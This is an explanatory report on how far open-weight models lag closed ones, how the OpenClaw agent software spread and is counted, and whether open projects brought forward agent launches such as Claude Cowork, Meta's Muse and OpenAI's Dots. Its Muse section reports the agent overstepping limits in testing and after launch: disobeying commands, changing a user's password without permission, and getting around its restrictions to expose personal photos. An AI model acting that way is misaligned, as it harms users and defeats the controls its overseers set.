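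On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the total. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one was three points on the previous version and 12 on the new one, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

Secrecy may not explain all of that increase, because Artificial Analysis changed the subjects and the difficulty at the same time. The gap was widest on two tests that Artificial Analysis does not describe as private, unlike its new coding and physics tests. Kimi scored 37% to Opus 5.5's 68% on a set of expert questions, and 34% to GPT-6 Astra's 63% on scientific work through a command line. But Kimi beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which also tests command-line work. The average gap of 12 points therefore includes one test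 where the open model led and others where it scored about half as much as the leader.

Points also do not convert neatly into months. Within nine days, Kimi was 12 points behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 64 days behind on its Progress Index. By late November, the gap on the Intelligence Index had reached 18 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap grew because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

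Even a single open model can have several reasonable lag estimates. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* counts DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, as matching GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. The chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* pairs DeepSeek V3 with the older Claude 3 Opus, for a lag of 9.8 months. SemiAnalysis accepted a score of 94.1 as a match for 95.5, so part of the difference between the two estimates again comes from how close scores must be to count as equal.

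### Downloading a model and being able to run it

Nearly all of these comparisons use large open-weight models on powerful rented servers, and few people could run them themselves. Tom's Hardware puts the size of Kimi K3 at about 1.56 terabytes, nearly 50 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 specialised chips.

In Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower on the Intelligence Index than the best open model overall, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower. Both gaps are much larger than the three points between the best open model and the closed leader. On the newer version of the index in November, two of the better small models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini, each scored 20, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

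Hardware requirements affect how soon people can use an ability without any supervision. A hosting company can still monitor its customers, and anyone who avoided that in 2026 by running a model on their own computer had to accept a much weaker one. Well-funded groups are an exception because they can buy or rent enough hardware to run a large model privately. The published lags of four to seven months therefore apply more to them than to hobbyists.

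Researchers also have to decide when to count an open model as released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month, so at first people could use it only as they would a closed model. Kimi K3.1 Pro also launched before its weights were public, and Artificial Analysis listed it as the best open-weight model on 27 October, eight days before anyone could download it. The best model whose weights were already public scored 32, so excluding Kimi K3.1 Pro widens the gap from 12 points to 26.

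Raschka's rule of counting from the publication of the weights is better for most purposes, because a developer may publish late or change its mind, and a promise to publish gives outsiders no control over the model. But the launch date is what matters to a customer who only wants a cheap hosted model.

Closed models can also become unavailable after their release. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted that October. Customers who had built products on the models needed a substitute for those 19 days, and Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra to these customers. Lag calculations leave out interruptions like this because they count from the day a closed model was first released.

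In July, Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* argued that the US government's unpredictable decisions about access were encouraging companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Lower prices were another incentive. At the time, an average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's most capable model and $2.75 with Fable. A company might reasonably accept a model that is several months behind if it costs less and the company can be sure of keeping it.

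### Cheaper training and the leaders' head start

AI abilities can spread quickly while the same few companies keep reaching new ones first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model of training costs. Training becomes cheaper as chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021.

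In their model, a developer's performance p depends on the money i that it invests:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same investment buys better performance each year, which helps every developer, including the richest.

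Suppose a new ability costs $900 million to train at first and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. A company with $900 million to spend gets the ability immediately. A company with $100 million has to wait two years, while the cost falls to $300 million and then to $100 million. By then the first company, still spending $900 million, can train a model that would originally have cost $8.1 billion, so the smaller company is still behind even though it now has the original ability.

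When costs fall at a steady rate, the wait is

wait in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. In the example, the budgets differ by a factor of 9 and g is 3, so the wait is ln 9 ÷ ln 3, or two years.

Real followers have been much faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. If better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, an elevenfold saving would take more than two years.

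General progress in training therefore probably only partly explains why open developers stay close. A follower knows that a result is possible and often knows roughly how the leader got it. It can buy older training environments at a discount. It may also use distillation, though several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. The basic version of the model by Pilz and colleagues assumes that all developers benefit equally from more efficient training, but these advantages mean that followers benefit more.

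Other influences favour the leader. It can increase its spending faster than its rivals and keep its best methods secret. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the US had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and that American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. It suggested that the lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days on 3 December did not yet bear out that forecast.

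Pilz and colleagues also expect leaders to lose their advantage when a task has a ceiling. Once a cheap model does a job almost perfectly, a better model can add little. AISLE's FreeBSD test had such a ceiling. All eight models found the flaw, so the test could not have revealed any advantage Mythos had. The OpenBSD test left more room for differences, and most of the small models did poorly on it.

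Moonshot and Amazon paid for training and then published the weights, so everyone else could have a model without paying to train it, including people who could never afford to. Cheaper training alone does not give those people a model.

Under the model, companies with the most computing power will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous ability, and others will get it later. Pilz and colleagues recommend using the time in between to prepare, for example by having the strongest models find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Project Glasswing follows this plan. The plan may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be so much easier than defence that even a better model cannot protect people.

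If AISI's range of four to seven months holds for Mythos, the preparation period would end between August and early November 2026. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, warned in June that open models might soon reach similar hacking abilities. But AISI also cautioned that its estimate might not hold after an advance as large as Mythos, and test results for Kimi K3, the first major open release of the summer, support that caution. In tests by a US government centre, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

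## How agent software spreads and how its use is counted

Copying agent software costs almost nothing, while matching a withheld model can take months and a large budget. OpenClaw's design has spread through copied code, smaller rewrites, shared skills and hosting services. In *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Cochran (2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site where its developers share their code. Estimates put the number of users in the millions, but nobody has counted them directly.

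### Forks and smaller rewrites

A fork is a copy of a project's code that anyone can develop separately. GitHub users had made 48,274 forks of OpenClaw by 3 March 2026, according to *OpenClawd Releases Major Platform Update as OpenClaw Surpasses React*, an ACCESS Newswire press release from a company that sells OpenClaw hosting. Most were probably not new products, because programmers also fork a project to propose changes to the original.

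Other developers have written similar agents. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 30 of them, in at least eight programming languages. ZeroClaw, written in Rust, is designed to use little memory and processing power, and MimiClaw runs on a small low-power chip. GitHub's fork count leaves out rewrites in other languages, even those that copy OpenClaw's whole design. But some of the 30 may have taken little from OpenClaw.

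NanoClaw shows why people wanted smaller versions of OpenClaw. *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) quotes the AI researcher as wary of running OpenClaw itself. He liked that NanoClaw's core had only about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for him to read and check, and that it ran everything in isolated containers by default. Pirch and colleagues treat minimal agents and security-focused agents as separate groups, because short code is easier to inspect but does not by itself isolate an agent. Another group, including Nvidia's NemoClaw, leaves the original agent unchanged and runs it inside a protected environment.

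OpenClaw could lose users while its design kept spreading. Around the release of version 2.0 in August, TechSpot reported that Reddit users often recommended Hermes, another self-hosted agent, to newcomers, and that lighter clones had drawn away other users.

### How a skill reaches a stranger's agent

Suppose a father wants his agent to watch for emails from his children's school and send him a Telegram message about anything important. He writes the instructions in a text file, listing the school's addresses and explaining what counts as important. Skills in the common AgentSkill format can also include programs (Pirch et al.), so he adds a short script that extracts dates from the emails. He uploads the folder containing both files to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public directory of skills, where anyone can publish.

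A mother in another city finds the skill and installs it by typing a command. Her scaffold saves a copy and adds a short description of it to the model's prompt. When her children's school emails her, the model can follow the father's instructions using the mail tools she has already connected. She may need to change the addresses, and the skill may work differently with her model. Her computer can also run the father's script, though she has never met him.

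Skill authors rarely have to start from scratch. *Agents Unleashed* says that OpenClaw comes with dozens of skills and that most skills build on existing open-source programs that connect to public services. It also says ClawHub has hundreds of user-contributed extensions. The OpenClawd press release put the number at more than 5,700 by 3 March, and *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) gives a cumulative total of over 10,700. Pirch and colleagues report that skill marketplaces offered more than a million skills by about May.

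These totals count published skills, so a skill that nobody has installed counts as much as one on 50,000 computers. Authors can also use coding agents to write skills in bulk.

### Standards and other help from companies

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) helps agent software spread by reducing the number of connectors that developers have to write. If ten agents need to work with 50 services and there is no common format, developers might have to write 500 connectors, one for each pair. With MCP, developers add support for the format once to each agent and each service, or 60 times in total. Small open projects gain the most because they have few people to write connectors. Li and colleagues list MCP support as a feature of nanobot and Autobot, two of the smaller agents.

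Anthropic also developed the skill format that OpenClaw and related projects use. In April 2025, Google and more than 50 partners released Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents find and message each other. Companies also publish software kits with ready-made code for calling a model. In April 2026, programmers and their automated systems downloaded one of Anthropic's kits about 24.9 million times a week, according to *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*, an anonymous compilation of usage figures.

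Some companies work on OpenClaw directly. When OpenClaw announced its non-profit foundation in July, it listed OpenAI as a major donor and said Tencent had supplied full-time maintainers. Microsoft built its Scout agents on OpenClaw's technology and contributes code back. According to IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise*, the version for businesses began inside OpenAI, which then gave it to the foundation.

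This help can also serve the companies' own interests. Nvidia's *Nemotron Labs* claims that continuously running agents raise the demand for computation a thousandfold over reasoning models. This is a sales argument from a chip company, but it explains why Nvidia would give away software that makes OpenClaw easier to run.

### Hosted versions

Many people cannot install OpenClaw themselves, and some companies charge to run it for them. One of them, Openclawd AI, said in a February press release that self-hosting took 30 to 60 minutes of terminal work, while its customers could start in under a minute. Kilo sells organisations a version that runs the agents in managed environments with limited access.

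The hype around OpenClaw also attracted the founder of ai.com, who had paid $70 million for the web address and promised a secure version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skill. Willison (2026) found in mid-February that visitors could only reserve a username, and suspected that the product did not exist.

When companies host OpenClaw, more people can use it. Hosting also restores some of the oversight that self-hosting removes, because the company can monitor an agent or shut it down.

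### What each measure counts

People seldom remove a GitHub star when they lose interest in a project, so the total is a poor measure of current use. Stars are also easy to fake. *OpenClaw dépasse React sur GitHub avec 250 000 étoiles en 4 mois* reports that some programmers suspected some of OpenClaw's stars were bought or came from automated agents. Some users claimed that the software starred its own page during installation, but others disputed this.

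Downloads are a closer measure of use. OpenClaw's developers distribute it through npm, a public registry of JavaScript software that counts every download of a package. But a company's automated tests may download the same package thousands of times. Amplifying's *npm downloads* gives an example from early May 2026, when daily downloads of OpenAI's Codex rose from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for a week, then returned to normal.

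Updates also add to the count. OpenClaw says it published 106 releases in the 230 days before work on version 2.0 interrupted its schedule, so one person who installed every release would account for about three downloads a week. A hosting company, by contrast, might download OpenClaw once and copy it to thousands of customers.

Internet scans look for computers that respond as an OpenClaw installation would. In early March, China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) put the number of exposed installations at more than 40,000, while Ruan cites a count of over 135,000 in 82 countries. Because scans miss any agent behind a home router or company firewall, and can include servers their owners have forgotten, they are better evidence of unsafe set-ups than of total use.

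OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one account, publishes how much text each model processes. In June 2026 the five models that processed the most text were all open-weight, according to a Mozilla report described by Business Standard. But Google, Anthropic and OpenAI handled nearly half of all requests. The two measures differ because agents use far more text per task than chatbots do. If each of OpenClaw's half-hourly checks used 20,000 tokens, a day of checks alone would use as much text as 960 chatbot questions of 1,000 tokens each. OpenRouter's figures also leave out people who pay a model's developer directly or run a model at home.

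Researchers can count the code that coding agents contribute to public projects on GitHub. The AIDev dataset, first published in 2025, collects hundreds of thousands of pull requests (proposed code changes) from five agents, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Such counts measure finished work, but they miss private projects and agents that do not identify themselves. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* warns that estimates based on agents' own labels can change by 30 to 40% from one measurement to the next. It detected no code written by OpenClaw. An agent that mostly sorts email would leave no trace on GitHub, however many people used it.

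Surveys can reach users whom automatic counts miss. Mozilla surveyed more than 1,410 developers, and 79% said they used open models somewhere in their work. That share could include people who tried a model once as well as people who use one all day, and a survey of developers leaves out the retired engineers and schoolchildren who also installed OpenClaw. Survey results are also easy to misread. Business Standard gives 73% both as the share of large enterprises that have adopted closed AI and as the share of large adopters that got it into production.

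Companies have better data on their own products because users sign in. Meta's personal agent Muse drew more than 500,000 users and 2 million prompts in its first week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026). That is about four prompts per user, which suggests that many people were only trying it out. Companies also choose which figures to publish, and launch-week figures usually make a product look good.

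### What OpenClaw can count itself

OpenClaw has no accounts, so its developers know less about their users than Meta does. Each installation normally checks for updates once a day, and according to the project, these checks carry no user or installation identifier. By default, OpenClaw doesn't collect statistics about which features people use.

The developers have designed an anonymous way to count installations but had not switched it on around the time of version 2.0. Each installation would report at most once a day and include only the number of days since its last report. From these totals, the project could work out how many different installations were active in a month:

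active installations = sum over each day d of the reports with a gap of at least d days

Suppose an installation last reported the day before the month began, then reports on days 1, 2 and 5. The gaps between its reports are 1, 1 and 3 days. Only the report on day 1 meets the condition, so the formula counts the installation once. The formula would still miss users who had turned the reports off and count someone with two installations twice.

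### OpenClaw from February 2026 onwards

These figures come from the project's announcements, Pirch and colleagues, the OpenClawd press release, the anonymous brief and two issues of Openclaw Newsletter. Homebrew is another way to install software, mainly on Macs.

| Date in 2026 | GitHub stars | Weekly npm downloads | Another measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 198,617 | 909,000 | 1,768 Homebrew installs in 30 days |
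| Late February | 226,887 | 1.2 million | 3,284 Homebrew installs in 30 days |
| 3 March | 250,829 | 1.5 million | 1,075 contributors |
| April | Over 346,000 | About 1.65 million | 171,104 members on its Discord chat server |
| May | Over 360,000 | No figure | Sixth most-starred project on GitHub |
| July | No figure | No figure | "4.5 million new claws" a week |
| August | No figure | 4.7 million | 933 contributors to version 2.0 |

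The measures give different growth rates even over a few days. Between the two February newsletters, stars grew by 14%, npm downloads by 32% and Homebrew installs by 86%. Depending on the measure, a journalist could have described the same period as steady growth or as a near doubling.

The evidence conflicts more for the summer. Weekly downloads nearly tripled between April and August, but TechSpot described a fading trend and a smaller, more committed group of users, who mostly gave their agents modest jobs such as monitoring an inbox or comparing flights. Both could be true if much of the increase came from hosting companies and automated systems. TechSpot relied partly on online forums, though, and satisfied users often don't post about their software.

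The project's developers were still active. Version 2.0 included more than 16,000 pull requests, about half of all the project had ever accepted, and 569 of its 933 contributors were new. In a talk quoted by The AI Corner, Steinberger said that over 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change in eight months, and that almost 3,000 had code in the project. These counts are better signs of commitment than stars because contributing takes some effort, although agents may have written many of the proposed changes.

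### Scrutinising estimates of active users

Ruan puts OpenClaw's monthly active users at more than 2 million. The anonymous brief gives 3.2 million for April and labels that figure a third-party estimate. Since OpenClaw does not identify its users, any total has to come from indirect signals.

One of those signals can easily be mistaken for a count of users. In late January, Steinberger wrote in *Introducing OpenClaw* that the project had drawn 2 million visitors in a week, but many visitors to a web page never install anything. The 2 million figure resembles Ruan's, which may be a coincidence. In August, the ClawBeat headline *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) presented 4.7 million downloads as 4.7 million people.

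The foundation's figure of "4.5 million new claws" a week is probably also a download count. If it counted new users, OpenClaw would have gained 18 million users in four weeks, more than five times the April estimate of its monthly users.

A more careful estimate would make its assumptions explicit:

users who downloaded that week = weekly downloads × share not made by automated systems ÷ downloads per user

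OpenClaw had 1.5 million weekly downloads in early March. That could mean 1.35 million users, if automated systems made 10% of the downloads and each user downloaded it once, or 250,000, if automated systems made half and each user downloaded three updates. Both scenarios are plausible, and both leave out anyone who used OpenClaw that week without updating it.

Counts of registered accounts can also overstate use. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents, but Ruan cites a study in which only about 12% were active. App rankings can understate use. Similarweb ranked OpenClaw's Android app only 2,833rd among tools in the United States, but the app is an optional companion to an installation on a computer, and most users can message their agent through WhatsApp or Telegram instead.

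Tencent's cloud division reported 100,000 OpenClaw users by early March, and the project's chat server had over 171,000 members in April. Given these figures and the downloads, at least a few hundred thousand people had probably tried OpenClaw by spring. It may have millions of regular users, but the published evidence does not establish that.

### Where adoption stalls

Installation is the first obstacle. Version 2.0 made it easier by searching the user's computer for existing AI subscriptions and models, then letting the user finish the setup by talking to the agent. Keeping the software running can also take work. In July, users complained that the gateway sometimes failed to start after an update.

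Running costs put off some users. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped people from using their flat-rate subscriptions with OpenClaw and similar tools, so those who wanted to keep using Claude with them had to pay for each token. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a user's account of a year with OpenClaw, points out that the software was free but not cheap to use. Running a local model avoids token charges but requires expensive hardware.

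Security policy may be the biggest obstacle to the spread of agents in companies. Nearly a year after OpenClaw appeared, the foundation said that few organisations used agents that run continuously and that many IT departments banned them. Bans also make use harder to count, since employees who install OpenClaw anyway have a reason to hide it. The head of a security firm told VentureBeat that this was happening in almost every organisation, but he sells protection against such risks and gave no figure.

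Companies that allow open software often struggle to put it into use. Mozilla found that 51% of organisations adopting open models got them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. For AI projects in general, the rate was 67% with support from an established supplier and 33% for companies that did everything themselves. Suppliers may attract easier projects, so support might not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference helps explain why Red Hat and others want to sell businesses support for free software.

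### Differences between countries

China had the most visible rush to install OpenClaw. China Innovation Watch reports that five large cloud providers offered one-click versions within weeks. In March, nearly 1,000 people attended an event in Shenzhen where Tencent engineers installed OpenClaw for them, and some had flown in the night before. Freelancers on the shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu charged 100 to 500 yuan to set it up remotely.

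China Innovation Watch attributes part of this interest to old business software. Large Chinese companies have more than 150 IT systems on average, and about 60% of these are old and have no interface for other programs. OpenClaw can work with them by reading the screen and clicking as a person would. Exporting a report this way takes three to five minutes, while a properly connected agent could fetch it in five seconds. A company with no other way to connect its systems may accept the delay.

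China's industry ministry issued a security warning as the number of exposed installations grew, while some local governments offered subsidies to businesses that built on OpenClaw. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* contrasts the interest from Chinese municipal governments with bans at Meta, Google, Amazon and the South Korean company Naver. The governments want local investment and the companies want to protect their own systems, so the contrast is weak evidence that attitudes differ between countries.

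It is also hard to show that more people used OpenClaw in China than elsewhere. Chinese models processed 61% of the text on OpenRouter in late February, but that share is based on where the models were made, not where their users were. It would have included an American who connected OpenClaw to Kimi through OpenRouter, but not a user in Shenzhen who paid Moonshot directly.

Companies elsewhere may care as much about where software comes from as about its price. Mozilla says that Europeans are interested in open models partly because they want to depend less on foreign suppliers, and that Chinese developers release open models partly to build a following abroad. But both points apply more to models than to agents, and a European company can run OpenClaw with a model from any country.

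OpenClaw's daily update checks could provide a fairer comparison because they record each installation's approximate country. They would still undercount places where people turn the checks off or use a virtual private network, which can make a computer appear to be in another country.

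## Whether open releases bring company launches forward

OpenClaw became famous in late January 2026. Over the next eight months, Anthropic, Perplexity, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI all launched products that did some of the same things, usually with tighter limits. For most of these launches, nearly the only evidence of OpenClaw's influence is that they came afterward. The best-documented case is Meta's agent, Muse. OpenClaw gave Meta its idea of the product, but a commercial rival seems to have had more effect on the launch date.

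### The launches of 2026

Anthropic released its first general agent, Claude Cowork, on 12 January, before OpenClaw was well known. The release came seven weeks after the first commit to OpenClaw's code and 18 days before the project took its present name. In *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, Nolan (2026) describes a tool that reads, edits and creates files on the user's computer, at first only for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. In *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic explains the launch without mentioning OpenClaw. The company says people had started using Claude Code for almost everything besides coding, so it built a simpler version for them. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, Cowork's success then drew more people to OpenClaw.

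On 15 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. Within ten days Anthropic had released its own versions of two of OpenClaw's most popular features. On 24 February it released Remote Control, which let people send instructions from a phone to Claude Code on their own computer. A day later it added scheduled tasks to Cowork. Willison tried Remote Control that day and found it "a little bit janky", and at one point every prompt he sent produced an error.

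Perplexity launched a cloud agent called Computer on 25 February. A reporter for Fortune (2026) wrote that it sounded like "an OpenClaw for everyone else". On 11 March, the company announced Personal Computer, which runs continuously on a machine the user supplies (The Next Web, *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent*, 2026). Personal Computer reached subscribers on 16 April, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

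In mid-March Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people start Cowork tasks from a phone. One entrepreneur quoted by Axios called it "OpenClaw for grown-ups". In the same week Nvidia announced NemoClaw, which adds Nvidia's models and security software to OpenClaw.

The biggest consumer launches came later. On 9 July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can work on a project for hours. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, a set of always-on agents. Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an early tester whose agent noticed that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. By the time Dots launched, Google and xAI had personal agents too.

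| Launch | Date in 2026 | In common with OpenClaw | Limits at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 12 January | Works on files on the user's computer | Sees only the folders and services the user selects; asks before significant actions |
| Remote Control | 24 February | Takes instructions from a phone | One session per computer; the user approves each new action |
| Scheduled Cowork tasks | 25 February | Starts jobs at set times | Ran only while the computer was awake and the Claude app open |
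| Perplexity Computer | 25 February | Works on long tasks by itself | Works in the cloud, without full control of a personal device |
| Personal Computer | 11 March (announced) | Runs continuously on the user's Mac | Open only to Perplexity's Max subscribers at first |
| NemoClaw | Mid-March | Runs OpenClaw itself | Enforces security policies around the agent |
| Dispatch | Mid-March | Takes instructions from a phone | Needs Cowork running on the user's computer |
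| ChatGPT Work | 9 July | Starts jobs at set times or after an event | The user decides what it can access and when it needs approval |
| Muse | 8 September | Follows OpenClaw's general design; works through WhatsApp | Runs in the cloud; a second agent can block its actions |
| Dots | 29 September | Looks for useful work unprompted | Can only read the user's apps while doing so |

A shared feature does not prove that a company copied it. Only NemoClaw and Muse have a documented link to OpenClaw's design. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) says Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw. The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch 'Hatch' AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks*, which draws on internal documents, calls the agent Meta's consumer version of OpenClaw.

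The companies mostly restricted what an agent could do unsupervised. An OpenClaw agent that starts on its own can answer an email it finds, while a Dot working unprompted can only read it. In Muse, a separate agent called Sentinel allows or blocks each proposed action, or asks the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta chose not to request approval for every small action, because people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking.

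Anthropic has since removed some limits. It now runs scheduled Cowork tasks on its own servers, so they start even if the user's computer is asleep. Tasks that use a folder on that computer still need it to be awake with the app open.

### How to test for causation

An open project **caused** a launch if the company would not have launched the product without it. It **brought the launch forward** if the company would have launched later. The launch merely **coincided with** the project if the date would have been the same anyway. The size of the effect is

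acceleration = launch date without the open project − actual launch date

Suppose Anthropic had planned to release scheduled tasks on 25 April but released them on 25 February because of OpenClaw. The acceleration would be 59 days, or zero if Anthropic had always planned the February date. Acceleration can also be negative, for instance if accidents with an open agent make a company more careful and it delays its launch.

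Outsiders can see when a company launched a product, but they have to infer when it would have launched without the open release. The order of events can rule out some explanations. For example, OpenClaw became famous in late January, so its fame cannot have caused a launch on 12 January. But a launch that comes after an open project may have happened regardless of it.

Dated code is more informative because it can show that a company was building a feature before the open project appeared. Turland found Claude Code's multi-agent mode on 18 December 2025, so the community tool that unlocked it in January cannot be the reason Anthropic built it. The tool might still have affected the release date. The code for KAIROS, Anthropic's unreleased always-on agent, leaked on 31 March 2026, too late to show whether work on the agent began before OpenClaw.

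Statements by staff can reveal a company's motives, which are not visible in its code. They are most credible when the speaker is specific, has direct knowledge and gains little by making them. A company may prefer to credit its own customers for an idea. Journalists' comparisons are not company statements, so the Fortune reporter's view that Perplexity Computer sounded like OpenClaw does not show why Perplexity built it.

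A comparison with features that had no open rival can give a rough estimate of the acceleration:

estimated acceleration = average development time without an open rival − average development time with one

If a company usually takes eight months to turn a prototype into a product, but six months when an open project offers the same feature, the estimate is that the open project brings the launch forward by two months. This is probably too high, because open-source developers tend to choose features that are popular and fairly easy to build, and a company would probably release those sooner anyway.

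### Scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork

Anthropic added scheduled tasks about a month after OpenClaw became famous, so OpenClaw could have influenced the launch. Scheduling was also one of OpenClaw's main attractions. Axios reported that Anthropic and others were "fast-tracking" their agents because of the excitement, but it quoted nobody at Anthropic saying so.

In its January announcement, Anthropic said it would bring Cowork to Windows and add syncing between devices. It gave these as examples rather than a full list of its plans, and it did not mention scheduling. Anthropic was therefore already planning some form of access from other devices before OpenClaw became famous, but scheduled tasks could have been a later idea.

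The Windows version of Cowork is a useful comparison because it did not match any of the features that made OpenClaw stand out. Anthropic released it on 10 February, 29 days after Cowork's launch. Dispatch, which brought Cowork to the phone, came about nine weeks after the launch. If competition from OpenClaw had been Anthropic's main concern, phone access might have come first. But the Windows version may have been easier to finish, and one pair of features is too little evidence for a conclusion.

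The February version of scheduling was also basic. If a laptop was asleep at the scheduled time, Cowork didn't run the task until the laptop woke up. Anthropic may have rushed the release, or it may have preferred to start with a limited version. Timers are an old and obvious addition to any software that does repetitive work, so Anthropic would very likely have added one eventually.

OpenClaw therefore probably did not cause this launch. It may have brought the launch forward by some weeks, but the available evidence shows only that the two coincided.

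### Meta's Muse

The evidence about Muse is much better because Meta executives have described how the project began. Most of it appears in the Indian Express article *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*.

Meta wanted an AI assistant well before OpenClaw existed. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a memo about "personal superintelligence", and the company reorganised its AI division around the idea. But Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the team "couldn't quite point to what exactly that product was going to be". When OpenClaw became popular with Silicon Valley developers, Shah said, "it all kind of clicked". Nat Friedman, the head of AI product, ordered 200 Mac Minis for employees to run OpenClaw, and Meta committed to building a similar agent for non-programmers. By February 2026 Friedman was demonstrating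 Muse to Meta's board.

Shah was speaking after Muse had launched and may have simplified the story in hindsight, but he had little reason to credit a volunteer's project with the idea for an expensive product if it was not true. Zuckerberg had also praised OpenClaw months before the launch, on Meta's first-quarter earnings call. He described it as "a very exciting glimpse" of what should be possible, though "pretty rough" to set up, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is working on AI agents*.

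The launch date instead reflects competition from Instinct, a startup with 14 employees. By April, Meta had a version of Muse it could have released, but it held the agent back to work on security. In tests, Muse had sometimes disobeyed commands or led employees to buy from fraudulent websites. Instinct's own agent became popular in August. Three people with knowledge of a meeting that month told reporters that Zuckerberg, afraid of losing ground to Instinct, declared Muse ready despite the risks. In one recent test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission.

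Meta disputes that Instinct was the reason and points to the months it spent on safety. Zuckerberg said in an interview that he had held Muse back because that was "the right thing for people" (Asianet Newsable, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*). Both accounts could be partly true, since Meta could have delayed Muse for safety from April and then ended the delay when a competitor appeared. Shah told Reuters that the extra work had brought Muse up to "the minimum bar" (carried by Khaleej Times). But in the week of the launch, an employee reported that the agent had got around its restrictions and exposed personal photos.

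A comparison with Meta's other products adds little evidence. Its new AI team released Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, within about two months of Zuckerberg's memo, with no obvious open rival. But a video feed doesn't need access to anyone's email, so it should take less time to make safe than an agent that does.

OpenClaw brought Meta's launch forward rather than causing it, because Meta had already hired people to build an assistant and would probably have launched one eventually. OpenClaw helped Meta settle on a design sooner, though nobody can say by how many months. If the three people are right, Instinct then shortened the safety delay. Instinct may have drawn on OpenClaw, in which case OpenClaw also influenced the final date indirectly.

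### Better models and competition between companies

The best argument against a large role for OpenClaw is that companies would have launched personal agents in 2026 anyway, because the models had become good enough and competitors were launching agents too. On this view, open projects only made existing demand visible.

Better models could explain why OpenClaw and Cowork appeared within weeks of each other. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, made both more useful. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) writes that he had long regarded Claude Code as a general agent disguised as a programming tool, which mainly needed a friendlier interface. Anthropic did not need OpenClaw to learn this, because it could see what its customers were doing with Claude Code.

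OpenAI had been working on agents since before Operator, which it had reportedly delayed over security. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* notes that dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier the same month. The day before dots was unveiled, an OpenAI executive had said the company would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorisation. OpenAI was evidently still deciding when to release its models based on how they performed.

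Dots also arrived three weeks after Muse, but Muse cannot be the reason OpenAI built them. Three weeks is too short to build such a product, and OpenAI's staff had already been using Dots at work. Muse may have affected how OpenAI presented Dots, though, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) described OpenAI as plainly aiming at Meta.

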